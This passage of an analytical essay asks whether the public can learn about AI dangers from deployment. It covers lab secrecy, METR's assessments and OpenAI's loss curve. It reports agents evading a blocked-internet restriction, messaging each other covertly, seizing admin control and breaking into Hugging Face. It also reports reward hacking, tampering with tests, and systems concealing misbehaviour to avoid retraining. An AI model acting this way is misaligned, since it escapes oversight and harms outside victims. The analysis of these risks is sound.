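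OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, ties the case for broad deployment to a prediction about how AI develops. If AGI arrives in one jump, a developer can only practise for it by treating today's weak systems as though they were far more powerful, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, releasing the current system helps the developer learn how to make the next one safer.

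Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that OpenAI's post nudged the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, objected to OpenAI's reliance on experience. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would cause extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent it. OpenAI's post concedes part of the point by calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

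By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was putting more weight on slowing down. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026) said that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress, and that OpenAI would slow or stop developing or deploying systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Later that September, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits that would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits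 on AI models*).

These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer learns mainly from releasing models. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra while the model was still unreleased. The public heard about the problem from the company and the press, not from customers who had run into it.

### Would people notice a gradual change?

Society may adapt more easily to a steady series of slightly better models than to a sudden jump, but gradual change is also easier to ignore. People often call this the boiling frog effect, after the fable of a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it dies.

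The cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested part of the idea on climate change. One of them, then an undergraduate at Princeton, had noticed that although the town had escaped dramatic floods and wildfires, the local lake had not frozen over for several years in a row, and older residents missed skating on it. The researchers wondered whether hearing about a lost winter tradition might affect people more than seeing a temperature curve.

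*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) showed participants a graph of a fictional town's winters. One group saw winter temperatures, a continuous measure, and the other saw whether the lake had frozen each winter, a binary measure. The researchers generated both data sets with equally strong trends over time.

The lake group thought climate change had affected the town more than the temperature group did. Across 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66% of the temperature group. The effect is real, but the two groups' answers overlapped a great deal. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the work, adds that the lake group even believed the temperature had changed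 more. The results were similar with real data.

The explanation seems to be that people notice a steady trend better when they mistake it for an abrupt one. In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw the binary graph were more likely to report a sudden shift in the pattern, and they agreed more closely on when it happened, even though the underlying change was gradual.

This supports the worry about AI only indirectly. Participants saw the town's whole history at once, so the experiments did not test whether people get used to a change while living through it. The researchers also left for future work the question of whether people who notice a change more take more action in response.

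Still, the findings suggest that a government institute could report on AI by announcing whether any model has yet done a particular thing, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Developers, by contrast, often publish test scores that rise gradually. Sudden events, such as the launch of ChatGPT, sometimes get people's attention without this kind of reporting.

Even a clear yes-or-no event can attract less attention each time it happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, discuss this in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that around 2010, some people assumed the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective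 shrug". Each case had some reassuring feature, such as a contrived scenario or a low rate of attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it will not be news when a later system tries a little harder.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote this in August 2025. A year later, OpenAI decided to pause training, so familiarity with such failures has not made every developer indifferent. But the people who made that decision study these failures for a living, and the general public may be harder to alarm.

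### Missing jobs and uncertain causes

People may learn little from a change that everybody notices if nobody can tell what caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails and injures someone, the harm is fairly easy to trace to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act.

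AI's effect on jobs may turn out to be more like that of social media. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies not hiring people rather than laying them off. The two organizations name AI as a possible cause.

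Someone whose employer replaces her with software usually knows it, but a graduate who never gets an interview cannot tell whether the cause is AI, high interest rates or a company that hired too many people during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure is also the difference between actual employment and a projection of an earlier trend, so it depends on which years are used to calculate the trend.

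The timing does not establish whether AI caused the fall in white-collar employment. The fall began a few months after ChatGPT's launch, which is consistent with AI being a cause. But a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI can hardly have done enough work by then to explain a large early decline, unless employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work. It could explain more of the later decline.

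Forecasts cannot fill this gap. In *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers may need to change occupations, with a range of 6 to 16 million. Their estimate covers other automation and broader economic trends as well as AI, and they think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They expect over 70% of the decline to be in jobs in the lower two fifths of the pay scale, largely in office support, retail and transport. These workers partly overlap with the white-collar workers in the Burning Glass figures.

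If the missing jobs are the start of the disruption that Erdil and Barnett predicted, that disruption has so far been more spread out than noticeable. When a company never advertises a job, no particular person loses it, so no one complains.

Governments could make causes easier to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, partly because the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists find interesting. A labour ministry could ask employers who stop filling a type of job whether software now does the work. Many other harms from AI agents may be easier to investigate than harms from social media, because a company can keep a record of each step an agent takes. If an agent refuses a valid insurance claim, the insurer can check the record, and a court can order the insurer to hand it over. Some harms from AI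 products have already led to laws.

### When stopping costs too much

People may trace a harm to AI but depend on the system too much to switch it off. By the fourth year, the insurer in the earlier example has replaced much of its claims department with agents. If it then discovers that the agents are paying fraudsters, it cannot stop using them without leaving honest customers unpaid, because the people who used to do the work have gone. Its managers therefore have a strong incentive to call the problem minor and order a small repair. A government may be inclined to accept that judgment if it relies on similar agents to pay benefits.

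Wide use makes faults easier to find but harder to act on. Suppose an agent mishandles one claim in 100,000. A company that processes 10,000 claims a year will probably see no errors that year, while one that processes a million will see about ten. But by the time the fault is visible, many more customers and employees depend on the system.

Dependence on a technology does not always prevent its withdrawal. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, at an estimated direct cost of $20 billion. Airlines lost money and cancelled flights, but they could still fly other planes.

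Regulators can also restrict a technology without withdrawing it. Automated trading probably contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast, and left automated trading legal. Narayanan and Kapoor would give AI systems similar automatic stops and design important actions so people can reverse them.

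An automatic stop is of limited use without a fallback, so the insurer could keep some trained staff or a second supplier's model in reserve. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against relying on one model for many products, because an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. Computer worms spread in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Windows. But a second model helps only if it does not share the fault. An airline could replace a 737 MAX with an Airbus, but developers train their models in similar ways, so an insurer whose agent cheats might find that the rival agent cheats too.

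A product is easiest to stop before it goes on sale, because customers don't yet depend on it. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, no insurer had replaced its staff with the model. A fault that a developer finds early can therefore be much easier to act on than one that millions of customers find later, provided the developer is willing to act.

### Lessons from weak systems

The most serious doubt about learning from deployment is whether experience with weak systems applies to strong ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has studied whether AI systems might seek power against their designers' wishes, gives reasons to expect fewer warnings as such systems become more capable. The better a system can predict the consequences of its actions, the less often it will do something that gets it caught. A weak system with a harmful goal might clumsily copy itself to another computer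 and alarm its operators. A stronger one with the same goal might foresee that copying itself would lead to retraining, and behave well until it had a real chance of success. Experience with aeroplanes and nuclear plants is a poor guide here, because they cannot deliberately appear safer than they are.

Even very simple programs can evolve to conceal their behavior during a test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they multiplied. After each mutation, his program measured the organism's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment and resume afterwards. Ofria then varied the test conditions to make them harder to distinguish from normal ones. The organisms evolved to speed up their copying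 only at random times, which let some of them pass the test.

Carlsmith fears that AI developers could make a similar mistake. If they penalise every bad action they catch, the system may stop misbehaving or may learn to avoid detection, and the two outcomes can look identical from outside. He allows that detection can improve along with the systems, but he doubts that companies would respond decisively to the warnings they did get, because the profits and competition that tempted them to deploy a flawed system would still be there.

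Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent system that turned against humanity would win, so any disaster that people survive must come from a much weaker AI. The survivors may then choose the wrong remedy. If a terrorist tricked an AI model into helping make a bioweapon, AI companies might say that bad people were the real danger all along, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. Or they might say that the trick worked only because the model was not clever enough to see through it. Both responses call for more capable AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent.

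Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers understand their systems too poorly to learn much from failures. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. The engineers could redesign the spacecraft because they knew what each part did. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, often without finding out what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases that the two writers link to psychosis and suicide.

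This is a good argument against waiting for an unmistakable disaster, but it is less convincing about smaller warnings. A system could be capable enough to attempt a deception but not to get away with it. People who caught it would learn about deception directly, rather than inferring it from a terrorist attack. The main question is how long AI stays in that middle range. If progress is as continuous as OpenAI's 2025 post assumed, AI could stay there for several generations of models, giving people many chances to catch a deception. A software intelligence explosion could take AI through that range within months.

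Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about deception, which they regard as an important but ordinary engineering problem. A developer can examine the inside of its own system, which an outside attacker usually cannot do, and AI can also help detect deception. They also expect defences outside the model, such as secure networks and financial controls, to limit the damage when a deception succeeds.

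Some faults have recurred across very different generations of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an early agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by scoring points. It circled one area forever, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. The agent was far too simple to deceive anyone, but much more capable systems have since shown the same fault of pursuing the measure of success at the expense of the task. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list Anthropic's Claude models cheating on coding problems and an OpenAI model hacking its way to victory in a computer security challenge. In the laboratory incidents of 2026, agents also got round restrictions to finish their tasks.

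Someone who understood the boat's behavior could have predicted that language models would cheat on coding problems. Training that rewards a score encourages whatever raises the score, whether it is training a game agent or a language model that writes software. The general lesson carried over, but the specific repair did not, because moving the targets in the boat game does nothing to stop a coding agent from tampering with its tests.

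The same record is also discouraging, because developers have known about the fault for years and have not eliminated it. The record also includes only the cases that somebody caught. If reports of cheating became rare, developers might have fixed the problem, or models might have become better at hiding it. To tell the difference, a developer could train a model with a hidden fault and see whether inspectors who don't know what it is can find it. People still catch leading models cheating in 2026, which suggests that concealment has not yet put an end to this kind of warning, but doesn't show how much they miss.

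Experience with today's AI is therefore a better guide to some dangers than to others. A hospital that repairs its computers after an AI-assisted break-in will be safer against many later attackers, even if they use better models. A bank that learns to check an AI agent's payments can keep checking them when it buys the next version. But a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence about a system that can tell when people are testing it. To investigate that danger, inspectors may need to examine how the developer trained the model and what happens inside it, which they can't learn from customers' experience.

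## Whether research inside AI laboratories hides the warnings

The fourth premise of the argument is that progress inside laboratories keeps the public from experiencing AI's harms and learning from them, because a system that is never sold has no customers. How far this is true depends on how much evidence about a system gets out through channels other than its users.

### The channels a product has

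The insurer's claims agents from the earlier example have at least seven feedback channels. If their developer kept the same agents in-house, most of those channels would stop working or work less well.

| Feedback channel | With a public product | If only the developer uses the system |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Many people make unusual requests and complain about the results | Lost. Employees see faults, but there are few of them and they do similar work |
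| Customers' losses | A wrong payment or a refused claim shows up in somebody's accounts | Lost, because there are no customers |
| Courts | Injured people sue and can force a company to hand over its records | Weakened. Somebody outside must be hurt and must know what hurt them |
| Insurers | They count claims and charge more for riskier uses | Weakened. A firm that insures the developer can ask questions, but has few claims to count |
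| Journalists | They try the product and interview people it has harmed | Weakened. They depend on leaks and company statements |
| Independent researchers | They run experiments and publish the results | Lost, unless the developer invites them in |
| Competitors | They study the product and gain from publicising its faults | Weakened. They hear things from new recruits and have less to show the public |

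An AI system used only inside a laboratory can still harm outsiders. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The victim of a break-in can call the police, a lawyer or a newspaper. But some of the most worrying failures in a laboratory, such as a research agent faking the result of an experiment or tampering with its successor's training data, have no outside victim to report them or sue.

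### Few witnesses, silence and speed

The worry about research behind closed doors combines three effects that are easier to judge separately.

Some faults go unseen inside a laboratory because fewer people are watching. A laboratory that runs a hundred thousand copies of a model produces so much output that even rare faults probably occur there, but with no customers to report them, someone has to find them in the logs.

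When employees do find a fault, their company may prefer to say nothing. Publicity could help rivals, alarm customers or attract a regulator.

Events may also follow each other faster because AI is doing the research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that a fixed delay between internal use and release then creates a larger capability gap between internal and released models. A six-month delay contains half a year of progress at the old pace, one year's worth if progress is twice as fast, and five years' worth if it is ten times as fast. Faster progress shortens lead time proportionally, but it may not shorten the time society needs to adapt.

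A company can have one of these problems without the others. Giving outside researchers access lets more people see warning signs, and a legal duty to report discourages companies from keeping quiet about them. Both would make the first warning come earlier, but neither would slow the research. Strictly speaking, the fourth premise is only about how many people see the warning signs and whether they are reported. A laboratory that is open about its work could still move too fast for society to adapt.

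### AI 2027 and the case against secrecy

The best-known account of all three effects together is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step was his team's best guess at what would happen next, not just a story made up to be interesting.

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to build the next and keeps the strongest systems to itself. The public gets a cheaper, weaker version in July 2027. By autumn, an internal system does most of the research and has goals that its developers did not intend. The public learns of this in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the press. A small committee of company leaders and officials then decides whether to slow down. In one ending they don't, and the AI eventually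 wipes out humanity. In the other they slow down in time to prevent this, and a handful of people end up with enormous power.

So the public does get a warning in *AI 2027*, but it comes from an employee, after AI has taken over most of the research. A scenario can only show that such a chain of events is coherent. Still, its timing has not looked too hasty so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that AI was speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI.)

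Kokotajlo argued against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, also from 2025. He guessed that a new frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before it was announced to the public. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, a harder race with competitors and an order to stop. A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the newest systems could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

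Kokotajlo's historical model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly for fear of losing funding, but Soviet spies found out anyway. Some of its physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects arguments within an AGI project to have equally high stakes but fewer calculations behind them, for example about whether a well-behaved system shares its developers' goals or is pretending to.

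He also expects the company to tell the White House about the secret project, because a president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president who already knew would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race between developers more dangerous. He changed his mind because he came to expect that rivals would race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government would know what is going on even if the American public does not. As a compromise, he proposes that companies publish their internal systems' scores and let at least ten thousand outside researchers test those systems under monitoring, while keeping the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from terrorists. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking whether the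 systems are safe.

An AI company would find it harder to keep a secret than the Manhattan Project did, because the Manhattan Project had wartime censorship and didn't need customers. Kokotajlo acknowledges that he would be wrong if AGI has to learn from millions of interactions with customers, since nobody could then train it in secret.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reached a similar concern by looking at companies' incentives. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can. If those systems speed up research, a company may gain more from using them than from selling them, and so gradually reduce its public releases. It could then accumulate a great deal of power without outsiders detecting it. The other main danger the paper describes is a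 misaligned system working on its own successors.

Safety policies were slow to account for this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, complained in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that many policies focused on testing models before release. A model can do damage while its developer is still the only user, whereas pre-release testing makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still found limited external oversight of developers' internal use of their models.

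### Gradual for researchers, sudden for everyone else

The public could miss the warnings even if no company hid anything. In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Daniel Paleka argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research. Other work can wait, because automating it brings in money but does little to speed up the next model. Once a company has automated AI research, it can quickly turn to everything else. The change would therefore feel more abrupt to a teacher or a novelist than to an AI researcher, who experiences each improvement as it comes. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, because the most talented people are working on something else.

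Erdil and Barnett predicted the opposite order. If Paleka is right, the insurer's customers will get their experience with AI agents too late, or over a few months instead of years.

The evidence from 2026 partly fits his suggestion. AI systems already do a substantial part of Anthropic's research with little supervision, whereas Patel writes that, judging by the data, AI has not yet fully automated any white-collar job. But this comparison applies two different standards, because AI has not fully automated a researcher's job either. Companies also have a commercial reason to train their models for office work, and the more revenue they need, the less they can delay it.

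Paleka also argues that tests of how much research a model can do alone are a poor measure of how fast a laboratory is moving, because good AI tools can speed up researchers long before they can replace them. He thinks studies should measure the laboratory as a whole, but in 2025 he knew of no public study that did.

### How far ahead the internal models were in 2026

The clearest public sign of a gap between released and unreleased models came from mathematics, where readers can check the results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems. More than two dozen anonymous sources, whose accounts readers cannot check, told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones on sale, and that people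 inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote that the model Astra had probably been "our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Productivity rose so much that OpenAI brought some of its plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) also reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

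Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the kind of study that Paleka had found missing. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many test scores, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure drops to 1.4 if the calculation includes models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

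Commentators disagree about how much of this an outsider could have worked out from released models. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone were compatible with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace. The internal models ruled that out. But a 2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic's change of pace is visible in ordinary public scores. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic may have had the same speed-up a year later. If so, outsiders missed very little, and AI's contribution to the research may be smaller than METR thinks.

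The size of the gap is also in dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compared two of the internal models on METR's chart with public models of the same date. The internal models were 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. But they may be versions of the same underlying models as the public ones, so the comparison does not show how far ahead the strongest internal model was.

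Forecasts are a more practical test of what outsiders knew. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the field closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. Some of the surprise came from people who had not believed that estimate.

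Anthropic also told the public less than it knew. In its public risk report in August, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below double and added that the overall speed-up might plausibly be more than that. The public statement was not false, but it omitted how close to double Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

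METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public read this on 5 November, almost four months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable motive, especially for anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly, but the redactions meant that outsiders had to take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

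### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI gave the public another view of its internal progress on 22 November, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. To measure the loss, researchers give the model text it has not seen before, here from OpenAI's own code, and check how much probability it assigned to each fragment that came next. Better predictions give a lower loss.

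overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce the groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct fragment a probability of 37%, and the mathematical model 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to about 50%.

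In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted one straight line to the data for earlier models and another to the data for later ones. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. On those lines, it fell further in the nine months to November than in the three years before. The calculation excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

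This record shows outsiders that OpenAI has an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company sells. They could not learn this by testing products. The loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of OpenAI's chips would miss.

The loss can, however, be a badly misleading guide to what models can do. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that it was about the same for GPT-4 and for GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were roughly equal, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, so somebody who watched only the loss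 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

The sudden fall in 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reason. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the sevenfold change partly reflects the slow years before it and is weak evidence that AI has begun to speed up research. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and the company acknowledges that its test set is small. Two broader capability indexes do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR proposed on 5 December that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing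 longer outputs, but this is only a hypothesis so far.

Comparing losses between companies is even harder, because developers split text into different fragments and test on different material. The loss also doesn't measure behaviour, so two models could predict code equally well even if one of them cheated on every task.

The public also saw the curve late. The fall became steeper in February, but OpenAI didn't publish the record until November, when it did so voluntarily. Pachocki writes that the decision took some thought, since the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the release as rare transparency. Within two weeks, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cautioning that it leaves out reinforcement learning. So competition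 can keep such figures secret for months, but one company's disclosure can also prompt another's.

### Why a laboratory may not stay closed

AI companies need the revenue they get from selling access to good models. Anthropic is now listed on the stock market, so it also has shareholders to satisfy. This commercial pressure is probably the main reason the public has seen as much of AI as it has. OpenAI was still releasing new frontier models in November 2026.

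Patel doubts that the incentive will last. Before a release, a company has to build filters against misuse, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model to make slides and animated videos, which its own researchers don't need. This work slows the research. A company that believes it is close to superintelligence may expect to earn far more by getting there first than by selling its current model for a few more months. It might also fear that each release would turn more workers, and then the government, against it.

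A company can also make money from its best model without selling it. Mills reports that some people in the industry want companies to keep frontier models in-house and offer narrower products for business, science and mathematics. Customers could then pay for a stronger system's work without being able to examine the system, so society would lose many of the warnings.

The need for chips could force companies to deploy AI broadly, whether or not they want to. If automated researchers need ever more chips for their experiments, as Erdil and Barnett argue, a developer may have to build an enormous business to pay for them, so broad deployment would come before any software intelligence explosion. But investors can pay for chips before the revenue arrives, and a company can move chips from serving customers to doing research. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would clearly prevent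 further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, although Anthropic redacted its own analysis of the question. Hardware may still turn out to be a limit, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

Large purchases of chips and electricity are hard to hide, and so is large-scale hiring. Outsiders can use them to roughly judge the size of a project, but not to tell whether a new data centre is used to answer customers' questions or to run a hundred thousand automated researchers. A laboratory that automates its research may even hire fewer people, which could look like a slowdown from outside.

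Employees are harder to control than purchases, judging by the number of Mills's sources. Google's staff made it hard for the company to keep quiet about Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a project to analyse military drone footage. Kokotajlo expects leaks to become less likely, because automated research needs fewer people and companies will divide those people into tighter groups. Leaks also tend to be vague. Mills's readers learn that the newest models are difficult to contain in internal tests, but not which tests showed this or how often the models escaped. A regulator could open an inquiry on that basis but would struggle to write a rule.

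Companies also like to publish impressive results. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, governments could tell from public information that AI could do original research at the highest level. But the company decides which results to publish and when, and checking the proof doesn't reveal whether the model obeyed its instructions while producing it.

Patel would restore the missing channels by law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel would also require the company to let the public use the model for at least 90 days first. He argues that a company that does not trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

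Patel's rule would let more people notice warnings, but it would also slow the research and give criminals stronger tools. If some of Mills's sources are right that the newest models cannot be released safely, the rule would stop the research altogether. Users would still miss some faults, because they would not run the model on the laboratory's own network or let it train a successor. The companies also use something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, according to the forecaster Peter Wildeford.

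### What still gets out

Internal use therefore removes the warnings that come from ordinary users, customers' losses and experiments by researchers the company has not invited, because these all depend on access to the product. Courts, insurers, journalists and competitors can do less, though they can still act when a system harms an outsider or an employee talks. Outsiders can still learn from hardware purchases, published results, voluntary disclosures such as the loss curve, and the outside evaluators whom some developers now admit.

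Most of the remaining evidence is about capability. In 2026 an attentive outsider could tell that the internal models were strong and that progress was probably speeding up, though some of the proof came months late. It was much harder to learn how those models behaved unless the laboratory disclosed it, someone leaked it, or a model harmed someone outside. The fourth premise is too strong as a general claim about laboratories, but it is largely right about forms of misalignment in which a system deceives its developer and harms nobody else until later.

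## The laboratory incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Over the next three months, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also acted on the real internet during tests. The public learned a good deal in these cases, though often late, whereas under the fourth premise it would learn little about systems that work only for their developers.

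### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running routine tests of how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI explained that the models had reached the internet on 8 July and searched for solutions to the test problems. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions and broke into the company's systems to look for them. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part.

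Between 11 and 13 July, the models compromised parts of the infrastructure behind Hugging Face's service. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They stored what they had collected in an account belonging to a customer of another company. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to the break-in. A day later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI announced on 21 July that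 its models were responsible.

The victim had therefore noticed the attack before the developer did. Hugging Face might also have traced it to OpenAI without help, because its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server.

The following day, Fortune (2026) called the incident a warning shot, but details came slowly. Fortune reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about it on 23 July. The company then promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details so the rest of the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

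### What OpenAI had already seen

The technical report also showed that the problems had begun two months earlier. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a training task that required internet access, which was blocked, and the agent tried to get around the block. Within a week, agents were leaving messages for one another on a shared internal server. By 26 May, some had reached the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI observed both the messages and instances of forbidden internet access.

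On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the server to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity disabled the server, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and tightened the restrictions. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

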